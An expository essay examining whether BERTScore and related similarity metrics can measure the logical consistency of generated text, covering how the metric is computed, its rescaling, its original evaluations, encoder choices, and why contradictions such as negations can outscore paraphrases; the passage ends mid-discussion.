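# Can BERTScore and Other Similarity Metrics Measure Whether Generated Text Is Logically Consistent?

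## The question, and the argument for using similarity as a stand-in

BERTScore is an automatic metric for computer-generated text. It compares the text with one that a person wrote for the same purpose and scores how close the two are in meaning. Its inventors tested it on machine translations and image captions. Researchers have since applied it to summaries, dialogue, stories and answers to scientific questions, and some of them use the score to judge other properties, such as whether a text agrees with its source or contradicts itself.

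Two programs might be scored against the human-written sentence *people like foreign cars*. One produces *consumers prefer imported cars*, which keeps the meaning but changes three of the four words. The other produces *people dislike foreign cars*, which changes only one word but reverses the meaning. A metric that counts shared words wrongly ranks the second sentence higher, because three of its four words match and only one of the first sentence's does. BERTScore instead measures how closely related the words are, so it ranks the two correctly only if three near-synonyms lower the score less than one reversed verb does.

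### From word overlap to embeddings

The sentence the person wrote is the *reference*, and the sentences the programs produced are *candidates*. Often a candidate also has to fit a *context*, such as a prompt, a source document, or the earlier part of a story. An automatic metric is a procedure that computes a score from these texts without anyone having to read them.

People prefer to have human readers score generated text, but readers are slow and expensive. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds that scoring is hard because there is no single right answer and several qualities have to be judged at once. A good news summary, for example, picks out the key information, stays faithful to the article and reads as logical, fluent prose, and many different summaries could do all of this.

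The older metrics count matching words. BLEU, the usual metric in translation, counts how many of the candidate's short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, which comes from summarisation, mostly measures the share of the reference's word sequences that occur in the candidate.

In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) identified two problems with scoring text by the short word sequences it shares with a reference, as BLEU does. The first is that this can miss paraphrases. With *people like foreign cars* as the reference, BLEU scores *people like visiting places abroad* higher than *consumers prefer imported cars*. The second is that it barely penalizes some changes in word order that alter the meaning. If a candidate turns *A because B* into *B because A*, and A and B are long phrases, almost every short sequence stays the same and BLEU hardly falls, although cause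 and effect have been swapped.

BERTScore compares *embeddings* instead of looking for exact matches. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a language model uses to represent a word or a text. Words used in similar ways in the model's training text tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. BERTScore uses *contextual* embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the words around it, so *bank* has a different vector beside *river* than beside *loan*. The metric pairs each word with its closest match in the other text and averages how close the pairs are. BERTScore is one of a family of *similarity metrics*, which automatically score how close a candidate text is to a reference text. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of story evaluation, credits embedding-based similarity metrics with capturing meaning much better than word counts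 do.

Metrics that count matching words are still common, though. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found 634 uses of automatic metrics, including 95 of BLEU, 92 of ROUGE and 40 of BERTScore.

### Consistency, coherence, plausibility and truth

Two papers can report the same quality of text but measure different things, because researchers use the names for these qualities inconsistently. In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) report that earlier surveys of human evaluation found more than 200 names for 71 distinct criteria. They quote three papers that all report "fluency". One gives no real definition, one defines it as grammatical well-formedness, and one uses it for text that follows the grammar and "accords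 with the correct logic".

A short story helps to keep the ideas apart. Suppose the context is: *It is a dry July evening in Lisbon, and Mara is closing her bakery.* A program continues:

*Mara locked the door at six. The tram was full, so she walked. At home her brother had kept some soup warm for her.*

One text *entails* another if, given that the first is true, the second must be true or people would ordinarily assume it is. The story entails that Mara has a brother. It also entails, in the everyday sense, that she got home, although no sentence states it. Two texts are *equivalent* when each entails the other. For example, *the tram was full, so she walked* is roughly equivalent to *she went on foot because there was no room on the tram*. Two statements *contradict* each other when they cannot both be true, so *Mara took the tram home that evening* contradicts the story. A statement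 is *neutral* when the story neither entails nor contradicts it. *Mara is forty* is neutral because the story doesn't indicate her age.

*Logical consistency* is the absence of contradiction, either within a text or between the text and its context. If we add *Mara had never had any brothers or sisters*, the story contradicts itself, so it is *internally* inconsistent. If we instead replace the full tram with *it was raining hard, so she walked under the arcades*, the story is consistent on its own but contradicts the dry evening in the context, so it is *externally* inconsistent.

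How strict external consistency should be depends on the task. For summaries, *OpeNLGauge* (2025) checks whether the source entails the facts in the summary, which is a stricter test than checking that the two don't conflict. Mara's brother would fail it because the context never mentions him, but a program writing a story is supposed to invent characters. In their entry for consistency with the input, Belz and colleagues note that the absence of contradictions may be enough in some tasks. They also note that the criterion is "not about meaning similarity", which they list separately.

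*Coherence* requires more than consistency. Every sentence in this text is true, and none contradicts another: *Lisbon has trams. Bakers work with yeast. Soup cools if nobody heats it.* But no sentence follows on from the one before, and together they make no point. The parts of a coherent text are connected by order, cause and reference. Belz and colleagues define coherence as content that hangs together, and treat good ordering and good linking as necessary but not sufficient. Under the most detailed wording in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), raters are to consider causal and temporal dependencies between sentences. *OpeNLGauge*, following a definition from 1980, treats consistency as part of coherence, so on that view a story that contradicts itself is also less coherent.

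*Plausibility* is how likely the events are, given the context and ordinary knowledge of the world. Suppose the middle of the story became *the tram was full, so she bought it*. The story would still be consistent, because nothing in it or its context rules this out, and the sentence even gives a cause. But it would be implausible, because bakers do not buy trams. Definitions often combine plausibility with a related quality. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) defines consistency as agreement with known information, including common sense, which would make the tram purchase an inconsistency. In Belz and colleagues' taxonomy, the nearest entry is "semantic correctness", which covers logical soundness, common-sense knowledge and events in the right order.

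*Factual truth* is agreement with the actual world. If Mara walks home *through the quiet streets of Lisbon, the capital of Spain*, and the rest of the text never contradicts this, the story is consistent and reasonably coherent but factually wrong. Truth is an odd standard for fiction, since Mara doesn't exist, but it may matter most for a medical answer or a news summary. Some researchers deliberately exclude it from their coherence ratings. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an *LLM judge*, a large language model that rates texts against stated criteria, not to mark an answer down merely because its facts are wrong. The prompt still allows internal contradictions to lower the rating.

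### The argument in five premises

BERTScore compares a candidate with a reference, but none of these qualities is defined as closeness to a reference, so using BERTScore to measure them requires an argument that connects the two. Papers seldom give one. In the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, 486 of the metric uses (about 77%) had no stated rationale, and another 65 were justified only as following previous work.

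Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, studied 3,334 text-generation papers from 2020 to 2025. They found that papers on dialogue and summarisation regularly used BERTScore alongside ratings of coherence, fluency and relevance, as part of a default set. Two people then read a sample of 50 papers for statements of what each metric measures, and they agreed on none for BERTScore. In their checklist, Yang and colleagues warn against offering word overlap as evidence of logical coherence and recommend adding a semantic metric such as BERTScore. They do not say there whether BERTScore could itself serve as that evidence.

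So one has to piece the argument together from what people do with the scores. It runs roughly like this:

1. The score tracks closeness in meaning to the reference.
2. A text close to the reference does not contradict it.
3. A text that agrees with a good reference also holds together by itself.
4. Consistent and plausible texts will be close to the reference.
5. Agreement with human ratings in translation shows that the score works for other tasks and qualities.

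If all this holds, a high score is a sign that a text is consistent and coherent, and a low one that something is wrong with it.

Zhang and colleagues aimed for what premise 1 describes. They wanted to evaluate "semantic equivalence" and chose contextual embeddings because word matching misses it. Equivalence as defined above is all or nothing, but the score comes in degrees, so the premise must mean that the closer two texts are in meaning, the higher the score.

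Premise 2 infers a logical relation from a degree of closeness, and calling a similarity score a measure of consistency or faithfulness relies on this premise. *Faithfulness* here means external consistency with a source. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) proposes a composite score for stories that a program writes from research papers. BERTScore, computed with the research paper as the reference, has a weight of 0.2 in that score and is labelled "semantic faithfulness". *AvatarGPT* (2023), which presents a system that handles descriptions of human movement, lists BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE as metrics for "linguistic consistency evaluation".

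In a variant of the same step, researchers ask a language model the same question several times and compare the answers with each other, so each answer serves as a reference for the rest and nobody has to write one. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, first tested this kind of measure on answers to factual questions, after deliberately rewording the answers or altering their meaning. They then had five models advise a president during a fictional crisis between the United States and China. For each model, they drew 20 answers to the same prompt, computed a rescaled BERTScore for all 190 pairs, subtracted each score from 1 and called the average the model's inconsistency. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) does much the same with ten answers to each of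 63 questions.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), which compares ways to estimate how far a long answer can be trusted, shows the substitution unusually clearly. Its method needs a function that scores the "semantic consistency" of two texts, and the same formula accepts either a similarity score, such as BERTScore, or a score for entailment or non-contradiction. The second kind of score can come from a model for *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of sorting pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neutral.

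The reasoning behind premise 3 is that a reference written by a competent person makes sense, so a candidate that means about the same makes sense too. *YESciEval* (2025), a paper on judging answers to scientific questions, contains a similar inference. Four language models answered the same questions, and the researchers scored each model's answers using the other models' answers as references. They concluded that the outputs were probably "semantically coherent" because BERTScores were high among most of the models.

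Premises 1 to 3 concern what a high score means. Premise 4 is needed to count a low score against a text. *YESciEval* relies on it when it attributes one model's low scores on biomedical questions to incomplete or incoherent answers. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* does too when it treats lower scores between answers as a sign of inconsistency. How strong an assumption this is depends on the task. A source sentence determines most of what a good translation can contain, but the opening of a story determines far less of what can follow. Mara, for example, could have waited for the next tram. Story writing is the standard example of *open-ended generation*, where many very different outputs are acceptable.

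Premise 5 could support the conclusion without the others, because if a score reliably agrees with people's ratings, one can use it without knowing why it agrees. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) applies BERTScore to advice about air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, on the grounds that the metric correlates highly with human judgement. *YESciEval* gives the same reason. *BEAMetrics* (2021) describes how BERTScore's success in translation led researchers to adopt it in summarisation. But Zhang and colleagues used human judgements of translations and captions. The premise supports a claim about whether a generated story contradicts itself only if the agreement also holds for stories, and for ratings of consistency in particular.

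## What BERTScore and its relatives compute

BERTScore compares individual words, or pieces of words, in the candidate and the reference, and averages the results. It never compares the meanings of the two texts as wholes. Premise 1, that a candidate's score rises as its meaning gets closer to that of the reference, can therefore hold only to the extent that these comparisons capture the sentence's meaning.

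### The calculation

The program first splits both texts into *tokens*. It keeps frequent words whole, breaks rare ones into common pieces, and treats punctuation marks as separate tokens.

Each text then passes separately through an *encoder*, a neural network that turns a sequence of tokens into a sequence of vectors. Each layer of the network recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the same text. The metric is named after BERT, an encoder that Google published in 2018, but for English the software uses RoBERTa-large, a successor with 24 layers, by default.

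An encoder's vectors differ from layer to layer, so someone has to choose which layer to use. Zhang and colleagues tested the layers of twelve encoders, mostly on translations from 2016 that people had already rated. For each encoder, they chose the layer whose scores agreed best with the ratings, which was the 17th for RoBERTa-large. Agreement dropped in the final layers. They therefore used human ratings to choose the layer, although the encoders weren't trained on human ratings.

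BERTScore then computes the *cosine similarity* of every reference token with every candidate token. This depends only on the angle between the two tokens' vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The program scales all vectors to length 1 beforehand, so the cosine of two vectors *r* and *c* is their inner product, *r · c*, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

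For each reference token, the program keeps only the highest of its similarities. The average of these is the *recall*. The same procedure starting from the candidate's tokens gives the *precision*. If the reference has *m* tokens with vectors r₁ to rₘ, and the candidate has *n* tokens with vectors c₁ to cₙ, the formulas are:

Recall: R = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ (rᵢ · cⱼ)

Precision: P = (1/n) · Σⱼ maxᵢ (rᵢ · cⱼ)

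F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall falls when the candidate leaves out something in the reference, and precision falls when the candidate adds something. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the lower value. Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 for general use. With several references, the program scores the candidate against each and keeps the highest score.

The matching is *greedy*: every token gets its best partner regardless of how the other tokens fare, so two tokens can share one. An invented example shows what this does. Suppose the reference is *dogs chase cats*, the candidate is *cats chase dogs*, and the similarities are these:

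| Reference token | Candidate *cats* | Candidate *chase* | Candidate *dogs* | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dogs* | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| *chase* | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| *cats* | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Recall is (0.92 + 0.95 + 0.93) / 3, or 0.933. The highest values in the three columns are the same three numbers, so precision and F1 are also 0.933. The animals have swapped places, but the score is still close to the 1 that an exact copy would get.

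The score drops slightly only because each word's vector depends on its context. *Dogs* at the start of a sentence about chasing gets a slightly different vector from *dogs* at the end of one. If every word had one fixed vector, as in older embedding models, all three matches would be perfect and the swap would not lower the score. The formulas have no term for word order or for who did what to whom, so this information can affect the score only through the vectors. Researchers built PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs with swapped words, to measure how much of it does.

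Users can also weight the tokens. Rare words usually tell more about a sentence's content than common ones, so Zhang and colleagues offer *inverse document frequency* (idf) as an option. The weight of a token *w* is

idf(w) = −log (share of the reference sentences that contain w)

and weighted recall is the sum of each reference token's highest similarity times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights. Apart from a small correction for unseen tokens, a token that occurs in every reference has a weight of 0. One that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.69, and one that occurs in a hundredth of them has a weight of 4.6. If *dogs* and *cats* had twice the weight of *chase* in the example, the score would be 0.930 instead of 0.933, because weighting cannot help when both sentences contain the same words. It may even do harm where *not* is frequent, since a negation then counts for less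 than an ordinary noun.

The weights come from the reference sentences, so the same two sentences can get different scores in different test sets. Zhang and colleagues warn in their software's documentation that the weights become unreliable when there are few references. The software leaves weighting off by default.

The documentation also notes that BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, two of which mark the beginning and end. The software cuts off everything after the first 510, which is roughly 400 English words. If a character dies in the opening of a 2,000-word story and turns up alive in the last scene, the contradiction doesn't affect the score because the last scene has been cut off.

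### Why raw scores crowd near the top

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores usually fall within a small part of that range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note that accompanies the software, reports that scores from RoBERTa-large are often between 0.85 and 0.95. According to the developers' release notes, reproduced on PyUp, good and bad examples get very similar scores even when the metric ranks them correctly.

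Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the geometry of the embeddings. In many encoders, all vectors point partly in the same direction, so even unrelated words have a fairly high cosine similarity. The matching step raises scores further because it keeps only the highest similarity for each token. Almost any two English sentences share a full stop, and often an article or preposition.

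To make the numbers easier to read, Zhang and colleagues estimate a baseline, *b*, which is the score that two unrelated sentences get on average. They take sentences from a large collection of web pages, pair them at random and average the BERTScores of the pairs. The paper gives the number of pairs as a million, the software note as half a million. Each combination of language, encoder and layer has its own baseline, and so do precision, recall and F1. The rescaled score is

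(score − b) / (1 − b)

An exact copy still gets 1, a pair no more alike than two random sentences gets about 0, and less similar pairs can fall below 0. In the software's documentation, a raw F1 of 0.959 from RoBERTa-large becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, the score for *cats chase dogs* drops from 0.933 to 0.61. The average score of the German-to-English translations in a 2018 test set drops from 0.9311 to 0.5758.

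Rescaling is linear, so it changes neither the ranking of candidates nor the correlation with human ratings. It only changes how good the scores seem to a reader. A raw score of 0.87 from RoBERTa-large sounds excellent but rescales to 0.24, whereas a rescaled score of 0.87 corresponds to a raw score of 0.978. If a paper reports "BERTScore 0.87" without saying whether the score is rescaled, readers cannot tell whether it indicates a near-copy or a loosely related sentence.

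Rescaling doesn't add a point where agreement turns into contradiction, either. Zero represents two unrelated sentences. A sentence that contradicts the reference is usually about the same people and events, so it is likely to score well above zero.

### What the original tests found

When Zhang and colleagues introduced BERTScore, they tested it on the output of 363 systems, 351 for translation and 12 for image captioning. The systems are long out of date, but premise 5 depends on these results.

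The main translation data came from WMT18, the 2018 edition of an annual translation competition. *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Bojar and Graham, 2018) describes how the organisers collected ratings for 149 systems in 14 translation directions. Raters saw each machine translation next to a reference in the same language, so they didn't need to know the language of the original. They rated how adequately the translation expressed the reference's meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. The raters were researchers, in-house evaluators at Amazon and paid online workers. They were answering almost exactly the question in premise 1, so WMT18 is a fair test of that premise.

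Each sentence had too few ratings to correlate them with the metric scores directly. The organisers therefore paired translations of the same source sentence and kept the pairs whose ratings differed by more than 25 points. A metric orders a pair correctly if it gives the higher-rated translation the higher score; a tie counts as an error. The published figure, a variant of Kendall's correlation coefficient, is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the total. Guessing would give about 0, and perfect ordering would give 1.

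For German to English, BERTScore's F1 reached 0.550 and BLEU 0.415, which means that BERTScore ordered about 78% of pairs correctly and BLEU about 71%. This was BERTScore's best result for translation into English. Its worst was for Chinese to English, where it reached 0.264 and BLEU 0.178, or about 63% and 59% of pairs. BERTScore beat BLEU in all 14 translation directions. But even for German to English, it misordered more than a fifth of the pairs, although human raters saw a clear difference in quality within each pair.

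Averaging the scores over everything a system produced left BERTScore little room to improve on BLEU, which already correlated with the human ratings at 0.94 or more in most translation directions. In one case, Turkish to English, BERTScore's F1 correlated less well than BLEU (0.499 against 0.657). But only five systems took part in that direction, and with so few, a single system can change the correlation a great deal.

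For captions, Zhang and colleagues used twelve entries to the 2015 COCO captioning challenge, in which programs described photographs. Each photograph had about five reference captions. Human judges provided two measures of each program. One was the share of its captions that people considered at least as good as a human-written one. The other was the share that people couldn't tell from human captions, which a Microsoft report on the challenge described as the share that would pass a Turing test. Neither measured how close a caption was to a reference.

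On the first measure, BERTScore's recall correlated with the human results at 0.888, or 0.917 with idf weighting. Its precision correlated at −0.105 and its F1 at 0.322. BLEU's correlation was close to zero, at −0.019. LEIC, a metric that was trained on this kind of data and also takes the photograph as input, reached 0.939.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that people prefer captions that mention the main objects in the picture. Such captions score higher on recall. Precision falls when a caption includes a detail that no reference mentions, even if the detail is correct. F1, the variant they recommend, combines the two and so shares this weakness. It did poorly on one of the two tasks in their paper as a result, so it matters whether a reported BERTScore is precision, recall or F1.

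A smaller experiment on shortened texts gave a similar result. People rated how well each shortened text preserved the original's meaning and, separately, how grammatical it was. Recall correlated at 0.64 with the meaning ratings and 0.29 with the grammar ratings, while precision correlated at 0.36 with meaning and 0.47 with grammar. F1's correlations fell between those of recall and precision for both ratings.

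Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual mistakes. They ranked 560 German-to-English translations from 2016 by human rating, by BERTScore and by BLEU. One reference called poor knowledge of German an obstacle to finding work, and the translation said English instead. That translation ranked 558th by human rating, almost last, but 131st by BERTScore. For the reference *Currently the majority of staff are men*, another system had written that men "predominate among the staff". This paraphrase ranked 77th by human rating but 525th by BERTScore. BLEU also misranked both translations, at 313th and 553rd.

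Zhang and colleagues chose these examples because the rankings disagreed so strongly, so they show what kind of error to expect but not how often it occurs. BERTScore also ranked a translation far too high when it replaced *Monday* with *Tuesday*, and far too low when it converted a height from feet to metres. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the metric has difficulty detecting factual errors.

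So premise 1 holds as a tendency. Across many translations, a higher BERTScore usually indicates a closer meaning, and does so more reliably than a higher BLEU score. For a single pair of sentences, the order can be badly wrong, especially when the meaning depends on one name, number or date.

### The relatives

Several other metrics keep part of this calculation and replace the rest. Of those described here, the most common in the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues were BARTScore (12 uses), BLEURT (10), MAUVE (8) and MoverScore (6).

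*MoverScore* replaces the greedy matching. It gives each word a limited weight, which can be split among several words in the other text, and finds the matching with the smallest weighted total distance between word vectors. Because the weights are limited, several words cannot all be matched in full to the same partner. This is a more principled way to match, but it would not help with *cats chase dogs*, where the greedy method already pairs each word with a different partner.

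The matching method seems to matter little elsewhere, too. In *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022) reran BERTScore and MoverScore with the same encoder on translations from 2017, and both correlated with human ratings at 0.718 on average. When they gave MoverScore a version of the encoder with extra training on natural language inference, its correlation rose to 0.737. Zhang and colleagues had tested MoverScore's components in a similar way and found that the matching method brought no consistent benefit, whereas the extra training helped both metrics.

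*Sentence-embedding similarity* compares one vector per text instead of matching tokens. An encoder produces each vector, often by averaging the token vectors, and the score is the cosine between the candidate's vector and the reference's. SimCSE, a well-known method for training such encoders, places related sentences close together and others further apart. One version trains on natural language inference pairs, pulling a sentence towards one that it entails and pushing it away from one that contradicts it. That should make the vectors more sensitive to contradiction, but the output is still a single number for how similar the texts are. Nor can a reader see which words lowered the score, whereas BERTScore's matches can be inspected.

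*MAUVE* compares two collections of texts, such as several thousand generated stories and several thousand human ones, rather than a candidate with its reference. It turns each text into a vector, groups the vectors into clusters, and counts how many texts from each collection fall into each cluster. It then mixes the two resulting distributions in varying proportions, calculates how far each original distribution diverges from each mixture, and summarises the results as the area under a curve. The score approaches 1 when the two distributions are alike. Individual stories get no score, so contradictions could affect the result only if they moved enough texts into different clusters. Stress tests, which insert known errors into good texts, can show whether that happens.

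*BLEURT* and *COMET* are encoders trained to predict the rating a person would give a translation. Their training data includes large numbers of translations with human ratings, such as those from WMT. BLEURT takes the candidate and the reference as input, while COMET also takes the original sentence. In principle, such a metric can learn that one wrong number spoils a translation, if the raters marked such translations down. But a network trained on judgements of how well a translation conveys a reference has not been trained to judge whether a story contradicts itself.

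*BARTScore* uses probabilities instead of similarities. BART is a language model that reads one text and generates another. BARTScore gives it the reference and computes how probable the candidate's words are as output, usually by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. A user can also score the reference given the candidate, or replace the reference with a source document. Swapping the candidate and reference generally changes the result, whereas in unweighted BERTScore it exchanges precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged.

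### The effect of settings, and the encoders in use now

BERTScore's results depend on the encoder used. The software supports about 130 encoders, and its documentation recommends DeBERTa-xlarge-mnli over the default because its scores agree better with human ratings. The "mnli" refers to a data set for natural language inference on which the encoder was further trained. However, BERTScore uses only the encoder's token vectors and drops the part of the network that distinguishes entailment from contradiction.

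Smaller choices also affect the result. According to the documentation, a faster version of the tokeniser gives different scores, an update to a supporting software library can also change them, and with RoBERTa a double space adds a token. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask users to publish a short code that records the encoder, layer, weighting, rescaling and software version. But Schmidtová and colleagues found no implementation details for the metrics in 57% of the papers from one of the two conferences they surveyed and 66% from the other.

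Such omissions can make results hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues reproduced BERTScore's published correlations to within about 0.003, but two of the seven values for MoverScore were lower than published, by 0.012 and 0.031. MoverScore's developers explained privately that they had prepared those texts differently, which they had not documented in the paper or the code. The problem was worse for a third metric, SentSim, which compares a translation directly with its source. Its developers had read the wrong column of a data file and correlated their scores with a translation model's own probabilities instead of with human ratings. After Chen and colleagues corrected the mistake, one variant's correlation for English to German fell from 0.48 to 0.06.

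Recent experiments show how much the choice of encoder can affect a score. *CREDENCE* (2026), which evaluates how well models split texts into separate claims, uses an F1 score based on sentence embeddings. A smaller encoder lowered the average by 3.8 points and another raised it by 5.3, but the ranking of the models barely changed, and only models with almost identical scores swapped places. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) matches the steps of a model's reasoning with reference steps. The best of four encoders gave an average F1 of 0.520, and the others gave between 0.471 and 0.479. Changing the similarity threshold for a match had less effect. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) scored the text that models wrote before answering open questions for its relevance to those questions. The score for the same outputs was 0.854 with one encoder and 0.701 with another.

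Rankings within one experiment are therefore fairly reliable, at least in *CREDENCE*. Scores from different papers are safe to compare only if the papers used the same settings. A fixed threshold, such as counting any score above 0.8 as consistent, is also safe to reuse only when the settings match.

Encoders have changed a good deal since 2019, but some evaluations still use older ones. *Cross-Examination Framework* (2026) computes BERTScore with the multilingual version of BERT from 2018. A newer library, documented in modern-bert-score's *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*, does the same matching, weighting and rescaling but uses ModernBERT by default, an updated design that can process longer texts. *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) also uses ModernBERT but sets the maximum to 512 tokens, the same as for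 the original BERT, so it does not use the longer limit.

For whole-sentence similarity, many researchers have moved to embedding models built from large language models. *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) compared several embedding models and got the best results with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. That model's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.38 with human scores for code reviews, which is still modest, compared with 0.22 for BLEU. By November 2026, *A Comparative Evaluation of BERT-Based and LLM-Based Models for Indic Sentence Similarity* (2026) was testing older BERT-type encoders alongside three recent families of embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding, EmbeddingGemma and Harrier.

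These models are good at the task that premise 1 describes. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) reports results on ten collections of text pairs that people had rated for similarity. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding reached an average rank correlation of 0.888 with the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model that can read both texts together, reached 0.885. Both models did worst on STS22, which consists of whole news articles, with correlations of 0.677 for Qwen3-Embedding and 0.736 for Gemini. Results for single sentences may therefore overstate performance on longer texts such as stories.

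Newer or larger models don't always produce better embeddings. Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, tested two dozen models on French speech transcripts. Raters had chosen the better of two faulty transcripts, and the researchers checked how often the same transcript got the better similarity score, using only pairs on which all the raters agreed. Counting wrong characters matched the human choice in 77% of cases. The best sentence embeddings, from the French BERT-type encoder Sentence-CamemBERT-large, matched it in 90%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B came close, with 89%.

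The choice of layer also mattered for both BERTScore and sentence embeddings, and the best layer varied so much between models that Bañeras-Roux and colleagues could give no general rule. The cosine between embeddings from the last layer of Qwen3.5-35B, a much larger model that generates text, agreed with people only 68% of the time, less often than the character count. When the researchers instead showed the same model the reference and both transcripts and asked it to choose, it agreed with people 92% of the time. The cosine evidently captured little of the model's ability to identify the better transcript.

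## Why a contradiction can score higher than a paraphrase

According to Premise 2, a text close to the reference does not contradict it. A similarity score can therefore test consistency only if texts that agree with the reference usually score higher than texts that conflict with it. This is difficult when one candidate copies the reference but changes the one word that matters, and another keeps the meaning but changes most of the words. For example, if the reference is *people like foreign cars*, the first candidate could be *people dislike foreign cars* and the second *consumers prefer imported cars*.

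### Direction and dilution

Entailment has a direction. *Mara walked home in the rain* entails *Mara went home*, but *Mara went home* doesn't entail that she walked or that it rained. Unweighted F1 gives both orders the same score, because swapping the reference and the candidate only exchanges precision and recall. No threshold on F1 can therefore distinguish the order in which the entailment holds from the order in which it doesn't. This matters most for faithfulness, because a summary should follow from its source but the source doesn't have to follow from the summary.

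Precision and recall differ between the two orders, but the difference doesn't reliably show which sentence entails the other. If a candidate only leaves out details, each of its words closely matches a word in the reference, so precision stays high and recall falls. This pattern gives the right answer for *Mara owns a red bicycle*, which entails the shorter *Mara owns a bicycle*. Negation reverses the relation, so *Mara does not own a bicycle* entails the longer *Mara does not own a red bicycle*. The unmatched word is *red* in both pairs, and precision and recall are much the same. *All the trams were full* entails *some of the trams were full*, but nearly every token has a match in both directions, so there is no clear unmatched word to indicate the direction.

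Unlike entailment, contradiction is symmetric, meaning that if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. A symmetric score could therefore detect contradictions in principle, but the averaging makes this difficult.

Suppose the reference has 20 tokens, and a candidate repeats 19 of them and replaces one with its opposite. The repeated tokens each have a similarity of 0.99 to their matches, slightly below 1 because their context has changed, and the replaced token has a similarity of 0.85. The contradiction therefore scores (19 × 0.99 + 0.85) / 20, or 0.983. A paraphrase in which every token has a similarity of 0.93 to its match scores 0.93. After rescaling with a baseline of 0.83, the contradiction scores 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.59.

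These numbers are invented, but the outcome hardly depends on the 0.85. If the reversed word had a similarity of 0 with everything in the reference, the contradiction would still score 0.94. One badly matched word lowers the average by its shortfall from a perfect match divided by the number of tokens, so a decisive word affects the score less as the text gets longer. With the original figures, the contradiction scores higher than the paraphrase in any sentence of three or more tokens.

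Inserting *not* into the candidate has even less effect on recall, because each reference token still matches the same candidate token as before. The *not* itself counts only in precision, as one extra token. Recall was the variant that did best on image captions, but if it is the only score reported, an added negation can lower that score only by slightly changing the vectors of the surrounding words.

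Sentence embeddings don't average token matches in this way, but they can also fail to reflect a small change. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. With the SONAR encoder, changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 between the two versions. Negating one of the sentences gave a higher similarity, 0.98.

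### Why opposites get similar vectors

A word and its opposite should have similar vectors, as assumed in the example above, because of how encoders learn. BERT and RoBERTa learn by guessing hidden words from the words around them. Both *hot* and *cold* fit in *the soup was too ___ to eat*, and in many other sentences, so giving them similar vectors helps the encoder guess well. The same applies to *Monday* and *Tuesday*, or *40 patients* and *60 patients*, which also appear in nearly the same contexts. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, list earlier findings that BERT represents numbers imprecisely, handles names unreliably and has a limited grasp of antonyms.

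A sentence and its negation share a topic and nearly all their words. The word that usually separates them, *not*, is one of the most common in English and fits any topic, so it provides little information about the words around it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives *I go to school* and *I do not go to school* as a typical example of contradictory sentences with high similarity.

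Scores from sentence embeddings may also depend on what "similar" means in the data that developers use. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) quotes the rating scale of STSB, a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, only pairs on different topics get 0. Pairs that aren't equivalent but share some details get 0.4, and roughly equivalent pairs that differ in something important get 0.6. *The horse is white* and *the horse is not white* share a topic, so they wouldn't get 0. A model that gives them a fairly high similarity is arguably following the scale's definition, which is mostly about topic and detail.

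Search engines have the same problem, because a document on the right topic usually counts as a good result whether it supports or disputes a claim. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a system to find studies refuting a biomedical claim. Their embedding-based strategies reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, about what one would get if the first correct study always came 43rd. A design based on word matching reached 0.750. They attribute the low score to confusing shared topic with agreement.

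### How much contextual embeddings register

BERTScore might still detect a contradiction because its vectors depend on context. A *not* or a swapped subject changes the vectors of the other words in the sentence, and many small changes might add up. Zhang and colleagues relied on this context dependence when they criticised BLEU's handling of *A because B*, arguing that contextual embeddings are "trained to effectively capture distant dependencies and ordering".

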